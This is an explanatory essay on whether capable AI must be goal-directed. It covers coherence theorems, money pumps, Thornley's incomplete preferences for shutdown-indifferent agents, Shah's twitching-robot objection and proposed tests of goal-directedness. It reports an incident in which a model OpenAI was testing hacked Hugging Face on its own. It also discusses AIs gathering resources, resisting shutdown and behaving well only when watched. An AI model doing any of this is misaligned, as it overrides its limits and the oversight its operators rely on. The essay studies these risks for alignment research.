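# Does powerful cognition require agency? Coherence arguments and the goal-directedness debate

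## Coherence arguments and the assumptions they need

The goal-directedness debate in AI safety concerns whether a system that reasons and plans very well must also pursue goals of its own. Much of the case for extreme danger from advanced AI depends on the answer. In the usual argument, a system wants some outcome, and almost any outcome is easier to achieve with more resources and without being switched off, so the system gathers resources and resists shutdown. Researchers call aims like these, which serve many different goals, instrumental subgoals. A system that pursues no outcome has no use for them, however well it reasons.

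An agent here is a system that chooses actions because of the outcomes it expects them to bring about. A nonagent, such as a program that forecasts the weather, may predict, reason or plan well, but it does not act to bring about outcomes of its own. It is harder to say whether a nonagent could be brilliant at nearly everything. Goal-directed behavior is, roughly, behavior that keeps steering toward some outcome when circumstances change, though its exact definition is part of the dispute. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) defines it briefly as "consistently doing whatever makes certain favored outcomes more likely".

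There are two different arguments that capable systems will be agents. The first is from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field, who holds that searching for plans that work is already most of what it means to pursue a goal. The second, the coherence argument, starts from the mathematics of consistent preference. On this argument, a system whose choices fit no single scoring of outcomes will lose something it values and get nothing in return. Very capable systems will not do that, so they will choose as if they were maximizing a score.

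### From a pizza cycle to expected utility

The best-known statement of the coherence argument is Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), which he wrote for the online encyclopedia Arbital and posted on the forum LessWrong in 2019. It begins with someone who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. She is about to get a mushroom slice and pays a penny to have pineapple instead. She is then offered a free swap from pineapple to onion, and another from onion to mushroom, and accepts both. She now has the slice she started with and one penny less. If every swap cost a penny, she would lose three cents each cycle, and nothing in her preferences would stop her from repeating it.

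Philosophers call this a money pump. Her course of action is a dominated strategy, meaning one that, by her own standards, is never better than some available alternative and sometimes worse. Here the alternative was to keep the mushroom slice. Yudkowsky notes that this doesn't require a swindler, since the penny can stand for the time she spent moving slices around. She loses it because her preferences are circular. No three numbers could score the toppings so that onion beats pineapple, pineapple beats mushroom and mushroom beats onion. Any of the six strict rankings of the toppings would have saved her penny, and the argument gives her no reason to adopt one over another.

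The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* shows that this money pump fails if she knows all three offers are coming. Suppose each swap costs a penny. She can foresee that at the last offer she would swap onion for mushroom, so accepting onion at the middle offer would leave her with mushroom, three cents down. She would rather stop at pineapple, one cent down. She therefore pays a single penny for a pizza she likes better than the one she started with, which isn't a mistake.

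The textbook repairs the money pump by reordering the offers so that it works against a chooser with foresight. She can first buy onion for a penny. If she declines, she can take pineapple for free, and if she declines that too, she chooses between onion and mushroom, both free. Reasoning backward, she expects to pick mushroom at the end, so she would take pineapple at the middle stage. Her choice at the start is therefore between onion for a penny and free pineapple, and she pays the penny, even though she could get onion for free by declining the first two offers and picking it at the end. This version assumes that she knows the whole sequence and can predict her own choices.

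A ranking shows which options an agent prefers but not by how much. Yudkowsky derives the amounts from trade-offs. Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades 8 apples for 2 oranges, then an orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples, and finishes with 5 apples and 1 orange. Her trades fit no fixed exchange rate, and she has lost three apples for nothing. Likewise, a hospital administrator who has $100 million and wants only to save as many lives as possible must act as if every life had the same price, though he need not have a number in mind. He might fund everything that costs less than $500,000 per life saved and refuse everything that costs more. If his choices fit no such price, he could save more people by moving money between projects, although this holds only approximately when projects are large and indivisible. A utility function is a table of such rates in an arbitrary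 unit, so doubling every entry changes no choice.

When outcomes are uncertain, their values have to be weighted by probability. Suppose an apple is worth 1, an orange 2 and a plum 0.5, and someone offers a coin flip in exchange for one apple. Heads gives an orange and tails gives three plums. The flip is worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.75, which is more than the apple, so the trade is good. Yudkowsky then asks why the weights should behave like probabilities. Suppose a person gives heads a weight of 0.6 and tails 0.7. She will trade an apple for a promise of 0.8 apples whichever way the coin lands, because 1.3 × 0.8 is 1.04. If her weights sum to 0.9, she will refuse a promise of 1.1 apples for one apple, because 0.9 × 1.1 is 0.99. Only weights that sum to 1 avoid both errors. An expected utility maximizer is a system whose choices can be described as picking the option with the highest probability-weighted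 average of some numerical score.

To justify averaging utilities by probability, the essay uses a puzzle devised by the economist Maurice Allais. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million. Most also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. If the utility of nothing is zero, the first preference requires the utility of $1 million to exceed 0.9 times that of $5 million, and the second requires the reverse. Yudkowsky shows how someone with both preferences can lose money. A coin flip decides whether she gets to play the first choice, and a switch determines which option she would get. Before the flip, her options amount to the 45% and 50% gambles, so she pays a penny to set the switch to $5 million. If the flip lets her play, $1 million is again available for certain, and she pays another penny to set the switch back.

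In a footnote, Yudkowsky describes his demonstrations as "more like intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist". As far as he understands it, the real argument for averaging is the statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, which he says he cannot reduce to a simple demonstration.

### What the theorems prove

The theorem people most often cite in this connection is older and belongs to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It concerns preferences over lotteries, that is, over outcomes with probabilities attached, and it has four axioms:

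- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers some chance of X (and otherwise Z) to the same chance of Y (and otherwise Z).
- Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then a gamble that is almost certain to give X and otherwise gives Z still beats Y, and a gamble that is almost certain to give Z and otherwise gives X still loses to Y.

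Preferences satisfy these four axioms if and only if some utility function exists whose expected value ranks the lotteries in the same order. An agent that breaks one of the axioms therefore can't be described by any expected-utility ranking. The theorem doesn't establish whether such an agent will also lose out through its trades, and showing that it will requires a separate argument for each axiom. *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), by the philosopher Gustafsson, is a book-length attempt to supply these arguments. Gustafsson finds compelling money pumps for completeness, transitivity and independence, but for continuity only an argument that is almost a money pump.

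People do reject some of the premises. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* retells an example by the economist Mark Machina, in which a mother with one treat and two children would rather toss a coin than give the treat to either child outright. No utilities for "Abbie gets it" and "Ben gets it" produce that preference. Yet the preference is surely not irrational, since she values fairness. One can answer by including fairness in the outcomes, but this makes the theory easier to satisfy. *On The Independence Axiom* (2026) argues that an agent can give up independence altogether without becoming exploitable. On that view, the pennies in the Allais story do not show what Yudkowsky thinks they show.

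John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, has complained that critics attack the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem although Yudkowsky's essay never mentions it. He thinks the theorems that matter are Wald's and one by the statistician Leonard Savage, which do not need probabilities as an input. He writes that they show, roughly, that a system either acts like an expected utility maximizer under some set of probabilities or wastes resources it could have kept. He is right about the essay, but the confusion is understandable because Arbital's *Coherence theorems* includes von Neumann and Morgenstern in its list of examples. The same list describes Wald's theorem as starting from "a quantitative utility function on outcomes". If so, Wald's theorem can show why an agent with a utility function should have consistent probabilities, but not why it should have a utility function.

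Savage's theorem, also a representation result, derives both utilities and probabilities from preferences. But *Savage's Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima* proves that, in Savage's original setting, an act can be better than another in every possible state and still have the same expected utility. The example needs infinitely many states, each with probability zero. Suppose the better act's utility is higher by 1/n in state n. The first thousand states together still have probability zero, and the advantage in the rest is below a thousandth, so the expected utilities differ by less than a thousandth. The same reasoning works for the first million states, or any larger finite number, so the difference must be zero. Standard repairs include restricting which sets of states count as events and requiring probabilities to add up over infinite sums. The problem is not a realistic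 concern for a physical AI, but it undermines the claim that Savage's axioms by themselves guarantee against dominated choices.

Wentworth has his own reservations about the known theorems. An idealized financial market wastes no resources, yet in general no single utility function describes it. The theorems also assume that there are resources the system wants more of. He suspects that the real coherence theorem has not been discovered yet, because so many partial results point the same way.

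### Thornley and the missing preference

The philosopher Elliott Thornley went further in 2023 and argued that there are no coherence theorems. He meant that no theorem establishes what the AI argument needs, namely that an agent either counts as an expected utility maximizer or is liable to pursue dominated strategies. The von Neumann-Morgenstern and Savage theorems do not mention dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments, in which a bettor with inconsistent odds accepts bets that guarantee a loss, constrain beliefs, not preferences. Wald's theorem does concern dominance, but it presupposes complete and transitive preferences. Some readers objected that this is only a dispute about the term "coherence theorem", and they are partly right, because Arbital's definition is loose enough to cover theorems that involve no penalty. But the objection does not affect Thornley's main point, which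 is about completeness.

Completeness requires an agent to prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them. Thornley argues that an agent can violate this even though it has to do something when offered A or B, because there are two ways of not preferring either option. One is indifference, which is sensitive to small improvements. Someone indifferent between two pots that each hold ten dollars will switch to whichever gets an extra dollar. The other is a preferential gap, which violates completeness. Someone with no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still have none when a dollar is added to the egg.

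An agent with gaps in its preferences seems vulnerable to a money pump. Suppose it prefers A to A-minus (A with a dollar missing, say) but has no preference between B and either of them. If it holds A, it may trade A for B, since it does not prefer A to B, and then trade B for A-minus, since it does not prefer B to A-minus. It ends up with something it likes less than A, even if it knew both offers in advance.

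But the agent's preferences allowed those trades without requiring them. It can protect itself by adopting a simple rule of never choosing an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. After trading A for B, it would then refuse to trade B for A-minus. It loses nothing, and it still has no preference between A-minus and B.

Thornley shows that such a rule never forces the agent to act against its preferences, given three assumptions: the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can reason backward from the end. Suppose the agent has turned down A and now faces B and C. The rule excludes B because the agent prefers A to B, so the agent must take C, which it likes even less than B. By transitivity, it also prefers A to C. Since it prefers A to both remaining options, an agent with foresight would not have turned A down.

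This affects more than the completeness axiom, because by Thornley's account Gustafsson's money pumps for the other three axioms assume completeness. Thornley's argument is weakest in assuming that agents know in advance which trades they will be offered. In later discussion he became less sure that this assumption should be made when predicting what advanced AI will do, and he granted that without it there may be reason to expect transitive preferences after all.

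Philosophers disagree about how much trouble gaps in preferences cause in general. In *Small amendment arguments*, van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) formally study tests like the egg-and-dollar one and conclude that they need not reveal a problem for rational choice. If anything, they suggest, the problem arises when the underlying preferences are complete.

### Would the gaps last?

Thornley is interested in preference gaps because he hopes to build agents with no preference between being shut down earlier and later. Such agents would have no reason to use resources to control the off switch. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and David Lorell argued that agents with such gaps play dominated strategies. We can picture an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee that acts only when no member objects. Suppose one possible trade would help the first member a lot and hurt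 the second a little, and another would do the opposite. If the committee considers each trade separately, the member it would hurt vetoes it. But if the members don't know which trade will be offered, both gain on average by agreeing beforehand to accept either. A committee that never makes such agreements misses these gains. If it makes enough of them, it starts to behave like a single agent with complete preferences.

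In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) replied with a more general version of Thornley's rule. The agent picks any currently acceptable plan that is not strictly worse than one it could have had earlier. Petersen proves that an agent with incomplete preferences that plans backward with this rule never accepts a sure loss or forgoes a sure gain, even under uncertainty. The proof requires only that no cycle of preferences contains a strict preference, so it does not need transitivity. Incomplete preferences therefore do not by themselves lead to dominated strategies.

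It is less clear whether the gaps survive in practice, but Petersen argues that they mostly do. If the agent foresaw every option it meets, its choices among the acceptable outcomes stay as arbitrary as they were. If unforeseen options turn up, some gaps may close, but only up to a permanent limit. Petersen gives the example of a hungry and thirsty mule standing between hay and water. Once the mule starts walking toward the hay, an onlooker can predict where it will end up, but it chose that direction arbitrarily, not because it preferred hay.

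Wentworth was not persuaded. In a published exchange with Petersen, he said that the agent's behavior after it picks a plan is what matters for the off switch. An agent that arbitrarily picks a plan in which nobody presses the button, and then defends that plan against its operators, is no improvement, he thought. Petersen answered that the agent has no reason to shift the odds toward either outcome at the moment of choice, and that Thornley's proposal adds conditions governing what it does next. Petersen had not yet worked out formally how the rule and those conditions combine. Wentworth admitted that he had never worked through the mathematics of applying the committee's bargains to a single agent.

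Another participant raised a sharper version of the worry, that the agent may avoid losses precisely because it makes the committee's bargains with itself. Petersen rejected this because the agent's choice between some options stays arbitrary permanently. This shows that the agent's preferences never become fully complete, but not that the gaps around an off switch would be among those that last.

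Wentworth and Lorell (2024) prove a small result in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*. They consider a world that moves through a series of states, each a snapshot with no record of how it came about. The current state and the system's action determine the next state. A policy gives an action for each state and time, and only the final state has any value. The theorem is that some policies cannot be optimal for any assignment of values to final states, except one that values them all equally.

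The main example is a world where every state can be reached from every other and the policy always stays put. At state X the policy could have moved to Y but didn't, so X must be worth at least as much as Y. By the same reasoning, Y must be worth at least as much as X. This holds for every pair, so all states tie in value. The general proof works backward from the end, giving each earlier state the value of the best final state reachable from it, and then chains such ties together.

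Wentworth and Lorell's theorem involves no adversaries or payments, which answers the objection that nobody will actually pump an AI for money. It also doesn't require exact optimality, because near-optimal policies yield near-ties. But its assumptions are strong. It assumes there is no uncertainty, which they call the most important sense in which the theorem is a toy. It also assumes that only the final outcome has value; if earlier steps could carry rewards, any policy would be optimal for some choice of rewards. Finally, it assumes that preferences are whatever the choices reveal.

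The theorem is sound, but it does not refute Thornley, because that last assumption presupposes completeness. Suppose an agent with Thornley's gaps picks A over B from one position and B over A from another, and does the same with B and A-minus. Under the theorem, all three must have the same value, so the description omits the agent's preference for A over A-minus. Thornley would say that the description is wrong, since the agent need never end up with A-minus when it could have had A. His rule also requires the agent to remember what it has turned down, and the toy world has no memory apart from the state itself.

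Gambles are a problem for defenders of gaps. Suppose a coin flip decides which of two boxes holds A and which holds B, and a dollar is then added to the left box. The left box offers even chances of A plus a dollar or B plus a dollar, and the right box offers even chances of A or B, so it seems one should prefer the left. Yet however the coin fell, the agent is comparing A plus a dollar with B, or B plus a dollar with A, and it has no preference either way. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue that one must prefer the left box. An alternative is to forbid an agent with gaps from dispreferring an option that never does worse than its rival, as the right box never does worse than the left. According to *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity*, any plausible theory that does this will violate transitivity, and the money pump for transitivity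 is more serious than the one for completeness. An agent with gaps therefore needs a worked-out rule for gambles, and philosophers have not agreed on one.

Even an AI that satisfied all four axioms might have almost any kind of goal. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, Bales examines the argument from exploitation to expected utility and suggests that a formal model of how an AI decides sometimes matters less than what sort of goals, if any, it is likely to develop. The axioms leave that open because they don't restrict what counts as an outcome. An outcome can be a final world state or a history, which is the whole sequence of what happened and what the system did. Rohin Shah objected in 2018 that if outcomes are histories, any behavior fits some utility function.

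## Shah's objection and the replies to it

Shah, an AI safety researcher, was answering a two-step argument he had often heard. The first step is that a superintelligent system will satisfy the axioms, so one can model it as an expected utility maximizer. The second is that expected utility maximizers gather resources and resist shutdown, so superintelligent systems will too. Shah accepts the first step but rejects the second, because one can model any system as an expected utility maximizer, including systems that plainly want nothing.

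### A utility function for any behavior

Shah considers policies that can base each action on the whole history so far. For any such policy, he defines a utility function U(h, a), where h is the history and a is the next action. U(h, a) is 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise. A system that follows the policy gets 1, the maximum, at every step, so the policy maximizes U.

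Suppose a robot moves its arm twice, each time left or right, so there are four possible runs. Its policy has three entries: its first move, its move after left, and its move after right. In this example, the policy makes the first move left and the second move right, whatever the first move was.

| Run | Score under U | Score if utility stays at 0 after the first deviation |
|---|---|---|
| left, right | 2 | 2 |
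| left, left | 1 | 1 |
| right, right | 1 | 0 |
| right, left | 0 | 0 |

The robot's actual run, left then right, gets the highest utility. A policy has three entries with two options each, so there are eight possible policies, and the same method gives each one a utility function that the policy maximizes. The method still works when there are chance events, because the history records them.

The recipe can fail if runs can end early. Suppose the robot has three moves and the policy's first move, left, breaks it. Following the policy then earns a total of 1. If the robot instead moves right, it earns 0 for that move but survives, then earns 2 by following the policy for the other two moves. A different policy therefore scores higher under U. A coauthor of an earlier paper with the same construction pointed this out in the comments and gave the fix in the table's last column, which keeps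 utility at 0 permanently after the first deviation. Following the policy then earns 1 and moving right first earns 0. Shah agreed and said he had been assuming that runs never end.

Another commenter had long called this the Texas sharpshooter utility function, after the marksman who fires at a barn and then paints a target around the hole. The name is fair, because one has to know the robot's policy before writing U down, so U can't be used to predict what the robot will do.

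Shah says the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem is still useful because it compresses the description of an agent's preferences. With ten outcomes, one could describe an agent's choices by listing which outcome it prefers in each of the 45 possible pairs. If its preferences are transitive, a ranked list of ten is enough. If the choices include gambles, there are infinitely many pairs, and the theorem shows that ten numbers still suffice. But the ten numbers can be anything, and the danger of an AI depends mainly on which outcomes it ranks highly. Shah also argues that if an AI would be dangerous in our world, it should also be dangerous in a world without chance, where it could foresee everything. In that world, transitivity is almost the only axiom that still matters, and it would be strange if transitivity alone led an AI to seize power.

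### The twitching robot

Shah's best-known example is a robot that just twitches. A random number generator could drive its motors, and some utility function would still give the highest score to whatever twitches resulted.

Some readers objected that such a robot could still be dangerous, since it could not twitch if it broke down and might therefore seek resources to protect itself. That would be true of a robot trying to twitch as much as possible, but Shah's robot isn't trying to do anything. If it breaks down tomorrow, the utility function that fits its behavior rewards breaking down tomorrow. Nobody can run a money pump on it either, because it has no preferences to exploit.

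One could also object that a twitching robot isn't intelligent. Shah asks us to imagine that the robot contains an excellent model of the world that predicts the result of every possible intervention but has no effect on the motors. If that system counts as intelligent, intelligence does not guarantee goals. If it doesn't, we have made having goals part of the definition of "intelligent". Shah agrees that nobody would build such a thing, but he points out that this is a fact about the people who build AI and doesn't follow from the theorems.

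Shah makes a similar point about the warning that a slightly wrong utility function could be catastrophic. A function might give 1 to good histories and 0 to all others, except that by mistake it also gives 1 to a history in which someone needlessly stubs a toe. This function is slightly wrong, but the error isn't catastrophic. The warning makes sense for functions that get a broad concept wrong, such as what people value. If programmers wrote an explicit utility function into a system, it would have to be fairly simple, and Shah expects that most such systems would behave as if they had goals.

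Shah's conclusion is narrower than many readers assumed. He thinks people probably will build goal-directed systems, for reasons unrelated to the coherence theorems, and he denies only that the theorems show this. His post's original title said that coherence arguments "do not imply" goal-directed behavior. In the discussion under Grace's essay, Rob Bensinger suggested "entail" instead, because "imply" often means "make likely" in ordinary speech, and the title now uses that word.

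### States, histories and resources

Shah's construction assigns utility to whole histories, including the system's own actions. An obvious reply is that utility should be assigned to world states instead. Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, examined both options in 2019. A traveler goes from San Francisco to San Jose, then to Berkeley, then back to San Francisco, paying $50 for each leg. If she cares only about which city she is in, she has spent $150 to end up where she began. If she cares about histories, she may value the round trip itself. Yudkowsky treats this kind of loop as a mistake, so Ngo infers that Yudkowsky cannot have histories in mind.

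But preferences over states leave out some goals that people have. Ngo imagines an author who wants at least one person to read her book in every year of the next thousand. No single state can show whether she succeeded, because records can be lost or forged. Shah contributed the example of a musician who wants to play a whole song, not just play the last note while falsely believing she had played the rest. Someone who refuses to lie, whatever the results, also cares about more than how things end up.

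A later commenter suggested a compromise in which coherence arguments still work if an agent cares about many future moments or a long stretch of time. On this view, they begin to fail only when the agent cares more about its immediate actions than about their consequences. The compromise covers the case of the author and her thousand years of readers, but not that of the person who refuses to lie.

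Ngo found two further problems that arise even when preferences are over states. An agent that is indifferent between all states can do anything without being inconsistent. And nobody ever returns to exactly the same state. When the traveler gets back to San Francisco, she is older and remembers the trip. To call her inconsistent, we have to decide that these differences don't count, and no theorem establishes which differences do. Ngo concluded that formal coherence is a poor guide to how real AIs will behave, and he preferred to talk about goal-directedness, which is at least openly informal.

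In the comments on Ngo's post, Wei Dai proposed treating two histories as the same outcome if no optimization process likely to exist in our world would favor one over the other. Nobody cares about the exact order of a robot's twitches, so no utility function over these outcomes could favor one order over another. Ngo replied that the argument would then rest on what designers want, and that coherence would add little. Dai's proposal also doesn't stop a twitching robot from counting as a utility maximizer, because a utility function could still rank the whole group of histories in which the robot twitches to no effect highest.

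Alex Turner has tried to show what most utility functions favor, rather than what all of them do. He proved that if an agent cares enough about the distant future, most random assignments of rewards to states make it optimal to steer toward positions from which many final states remain reachable. Twitching is optimal for some rewards, but they are unusual. This is a real result about instrumental subgoals, but it too depends on scoring states. If we instead gave random scores to the four runs of the two-move robot, the best run would be equally likely to start with left or right. Turner acknowledges the objection that designers don't choose rewards at random, but he doubts that it matters much.

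Wentworth replies that the theorems assume a system wants certain resources. On his reading, they define a system as preferring X to Y if it will spend those resources to get from Y to X. A system that wastes them therefore doesn't count as an expected utility maximizer, unless one picks a trivial notion of resources. For example, a bacterium searching for food has limited energy, and Wentworth expects the theorems to make predictions about its swimming that could turn out to be false.

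Shah agreed about the bacterium, and about any other concrete system where the resources are obvious. He was objecting to people who argue from "it is intelligent" without first establishing what the resources are or whether the system wants more of them. Wentworth thought this was a fair answer and that they basically agreed, though he still felt that many readers had come away underestimating how often coherence arguments apply. He considers recognizing a resource in an unfamiliar setting, such as a simulated world with strange physics, an unsolved problem.

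### Did anyone claim otherwise?

In a review of Shah's post, Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on the theory of AI alignment, accepted the core argument but doubted that Yudkowsky had ever made the claim it refutes. Kosoy took him to mean that an agent with goals must be an expected utility maximizer, which makes expected utility the right mathematical model for such agents.

Yudkowsky's essay supports this reading. It stipulates that the hospital administrator wants to save lives, and it gives the pizza buyer her tastes at the outset. On Arbital, he put the probability at 75% that any AI powerful enough to threaten humanity's survival will have been through strong, general optimization. He is unlikely to have chosen that figure if he thought the conclusion followed from mathematics alone. Shah replied that readers came away believing the stronger claim, so it didn't much matter whether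 anyone had intended it. He said the correction would have been very useful to him two years earlier.

Kosoy and Shah agree about the logic. Kosoy adds that even for agents with goals, expected utility maximization explains little unless one restricts the utility function. Kosoy sees Shah's example as a reason to improve the theory and would like theorists to look for better assumptions.

In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez tried to separate maximizers with goals from those without. He granted Shah's logic but proposed that behavior is goal-directed when treating the system as a maximizer is the best way to predict it. The twitching robot fails this test because a program that prints "twitch" over and over predicts it just as well as one that models the universe and uses the robot's supposed utility function, and is much shorter. A chess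 program passes because it is easier to ask which move would win than to work through the code by hand. Shah thought this test captured something about our intuitions but not about danger, since many people without technical training predict their laptops best by imagining that the laptops want something, yet there is no risk of those laptops taking over.

### From weak goals to strong ones

Grace argued in 2021 that Shah's objection, as people often used it, applied the wrong test. Even if every behavior fits some utility function, so that coherence rules none out, coherence could still make some behaviors much more likely than others. Whether a system is coherent also depends on what it actually wants and believes, which may be quite different from what an observer could imagine it wanting.

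Her example is an assistant program that offers to buy a gym membership for $5 a week, then agrees to pay $7 for a version that adds morning classes, and finally accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 a week for a membership whose morning classes are useless. An observer could suppose that it wanted exactly this. But if it wants its owner to have a good membership and to keep her money, and it weighs these two aims differently from one offer to the next, it is wasting money by its own standards. Both the program and its designers then have a reason to change it, and more consistent rivals have an advantage over it.

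Grace compares this to two parked cars. The couple in one car are happy to sit there, while the couple in the other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but we expect the second couple to settle their argument eventually and drive off.

Grace then gives reasons to think that becoming more coherent usually means becoming more goal-directed. A system that is indifferent to buying a red ball at any price from ten to fifteen blue ones will probably settle on a price of about twelve, and is unlikely to end up wanting one exact sequence of trades, as Shah's robot supposedly does. A more coherent system will also waste less effort, just as a company with one chief executive gets more done than a company that rotates three with different plans. Grace presents these as plausible guesses and says that nobody knows how strong the force is,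 and it hasn't made humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years.

Shah replied in a comment on Grace's essay that she had mistaken his target. He accepted the argument if we assume that a system cares about things and that these things are fairly simple, but that assumption already gives the system goals. He questioned whether GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of the time, cared about anything. Grace responded by distinguishing weak goals, meaning some drive toward something at least some of the time, from strong goals, which a system pursues consistently and effectively. They then largely agreed that coherence gives systems with weak goals a reason to develop strong ones, but does not explain why an intelligent system would have weak goals in the first place. Shah approved Grace's summary of the situation, which was apparently AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior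 of advanced AI?*

Ngo complained instead that Grace needs inner preferences that are distinct from behavior, but her explanation of what would count as one mentions a tendency to favor certain outcomes across a range of circumstances, which is itself behavior. He compared utility to a video game character's health points. One can prove theorems about health points, and they have some relation to real health, but we don't know exactly what it is. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that it would be a great advance to prove that a rational doctor doing triage must act as if patients had health points. Ngo agreed that this might help with triage, but he wouldn't want anyone to design an artificial liver by maximizing its health points. He thinks people make the same mistake when they reason about how to design advanced AI in terms of utilities.

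The example of the parked cars partly answers Ngo, because the couple's quarrel is real whether or not anyone can define a preference. But each person in the car could say what they want, and it is less clear what would correspond to the two people inside a neural network.

Grace had remarked in a footnote that an incoherent creature might have no reason, by its own standards, to become coherent, and she later developed this into a serious doubt. If a creature values an apple at exactly $1 and also at exactly $2, it will swap one apple for $2 and then the $2 for two apples, and it will make the reverse swaps just as readily. So by its own standards one apple and two apples are worth the same. If it thinks a loaf of bread is worth $2, the bread is worth both one apple and two. The inconsistency spreads until the creature is in effect indifferent between many things, much as anything follows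 from a contradiction in logic. Saying that it loses money for nothing relies on one of its valuations and ignores others by which it lost nothing. People do seem to become more coherent over time, and Grace asked whether anyone had an explanation that would also apply to AI.

She doubts whether a system has reason to change itself. That doubt applies less to pressure from designers and competitors, who judge the system by their own standards.

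### Whether training supplies the missing premise

Yudkowsky made an argument of this kind in a 2026 comment on Shah's post. Reinforcement learning adjusts a system so that it scores better on some measure. If the measure depends on later outcomes, a system that loses resources by trading in circles will score badly, and training will remove the habit. Evolution did the same for animals. Yudkowsky argued that training would also eliminate a preference for histories full of circular trades, which Shah's defenders might say an AI could have. He pointed to an incident in July 2026 in which a model that OpenAI was testing hacked the AI company Hugging Face on its own, as CBS News reported in *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* (2026). In his view, an AI with arbitrary preferences about each local decision would have been too incoherent to do this.

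Another commenter answered that the argument has two parts: that outcomes are what matter to the agent, and that if they are, a highly competent agent will pursue instrumental subgoals. Shah's point was that the argument needs both. A system that wanted only to avoid planning and to act at random from moment to moment would have no use for resources, however competently it satisfied that desire. The commenter agreed that training on outcomes is a valid way to support the first part, and strongly expected powerful future AIs to care almost exclusively about outcomes. But this expectation needs its own argument, and the commenter thought Yudkowsky's earlier writing had tended to assume it.

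A third participant complained that critics keep defining "coherence arguments" narrowly enough to make them easy to refute, when people use the phrase for a broad family of arguments that includes Yudkowsky's point about training. The second commenter thought that a forecast of how developers will train AI was a different kind of claim from a theorem about agents that already steer toward outcomes, and gave the example of a pretend stock market in a high school class. If the students didn't care about finishing with money and only wanted prices to match their favorite funny numbers, nobody would take the many obvious chances for profit. The third participant replied that such students would soon run out of money and that more coherent traders would then set the prices. The second commenter answered that this may be true of markets, but that the dispute was about whether an AI will care almost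 only about outcomes.

The second commenter is right about the logic. Yudkowsky's comment is compatible with what Shah wrote in 2018, since Shah said that facts about how people build AI could supply what the theorems lack. The Hugging Face incident is evidence of that sort, though one case can't show how widely it holds. Yudkowsky's argument is also limited, because training works against odd preferences only when they lower the score. A preference that doesn't lower the score, perhaps because the situations that would reveal it never came up in training, could survive.

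## What counts as goal-directed behavior and how it is measured

Shah showed that every system maximizes some utility function, so calling a system a utility maximizer doesn't distinguish a chess program from a twitching robot. A forecast that training will produce goal-directed systems is meaningful only if "goal-directed" excludes some behavior, and people disagree about which behavior it should exclude.

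Shah himself relied on intuition. In his 2018 posts, he suggested that a system is goal-directed if one can predict what it will do in new circumstances by working out what would best achieve a particular goal. He counted human well-being as a goal, but not "follow this particular policy" or "pick actions that start with the letter A". He admitted he had no theory to tell these cases apart.

### Five tests

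Adam Shimi, Michele Campolo and Joe Collman sought a firmer account of goal-directedness in a sequence of posts on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research. In their January 2021 literature review, they drew five tests for a definition of goal-directedness from philosophers, psychologists and AI researchers. The tests are easier to understand when applied to a thermostat, a chess program and Shah's robot.

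A definition of goal-directed behavior must restrict what counts as a goal. A sensible restriction would admit the thermostat and the chess program, whose goals are short conditions on the world ("keep the room at 20 degrees" and "checkmate the opponent"). It would exclude the robot, because the utility function that fits it is just a list of its twitches.

Attributing goals to a system should also help predict its behavior, as in Fernandez's test, which the chess program passes and the robot fails. The idea goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who was willing to include thermostats. They are a doubtful case, because "the heater comes on below 20 degrees" predicts just as well as "it wants the room warm". In 2018 Laurent Orseau and two colleagues wrote a program that compares mechanical and goal-based explanations for paths through small grid worlds. It attributed running in circles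 to a device and going straight to a particular zone to an agent.

A goal-directed system should generalize, meaning that it keeps pursuing its goal when its surroundings change. The thermostat can still regulate the room's temperature when a window is open, but not when a candle is under its sensor. The chess program can handle new positions, but only in chess. The robot twitches the same way wherever it is.

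The review also lists far-sightedness, though almost no one except AI safety researchers requires it, probably because the behavior they fear, such as gathering resources, takes time to produce benefits. The thermostat reacts to the present temperature, and the robot doesn't look ahead either. The chess program looks many moves ahead, but never past the end of the game.

The reviewers distinguish two aspects of competence, how much a system can ultimately achieve and how efficiently it moves toward its goal. They require only a minimum of achievement, since a weak chess program aims at checkmate as much as a strong one does. But a more goal-directed system should be more efficient. A thermostat with a weak heater is efficient in this sense if it runs the heater whenever the room is cold. Efficiency doesn't apply to the robot, because it has no goal to move toward.

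The robot therefore fails every test, and whether the thermostat counts as goal-directed depends on which tests matter most. The chess program passes them all within its game and is still harmless, because its goal and its plans don't extend beyond the board. How widely a system generalizes and how far ahead it plans matter a great deal for an argument about danger.

One commenter objected to collecting intuitions at all, preferring to look for a definition that makes the arguments about AI risk work and to reject the arguments if there isn't one. Shah would choose between definitions in the same way. Shimi replied that proving no such definition exists looked extremely hard. He was betting that the arguments would hold up about equally well under any definition close to the common intuitions.

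Ngo preferred to define goal-directedness by what happens inside a system, for example whether it considers many plans and picks one based on the value of its outcome. A system's behavior might mislead people if it behaves well only because it knows they are testing it. LessWrong's reference page *Goal-Directedness* allows for both internal and behavioral definitions. It calls a system implicitly goal-directed if its policy steers the environment toward certain states without any internal representation of a goal.

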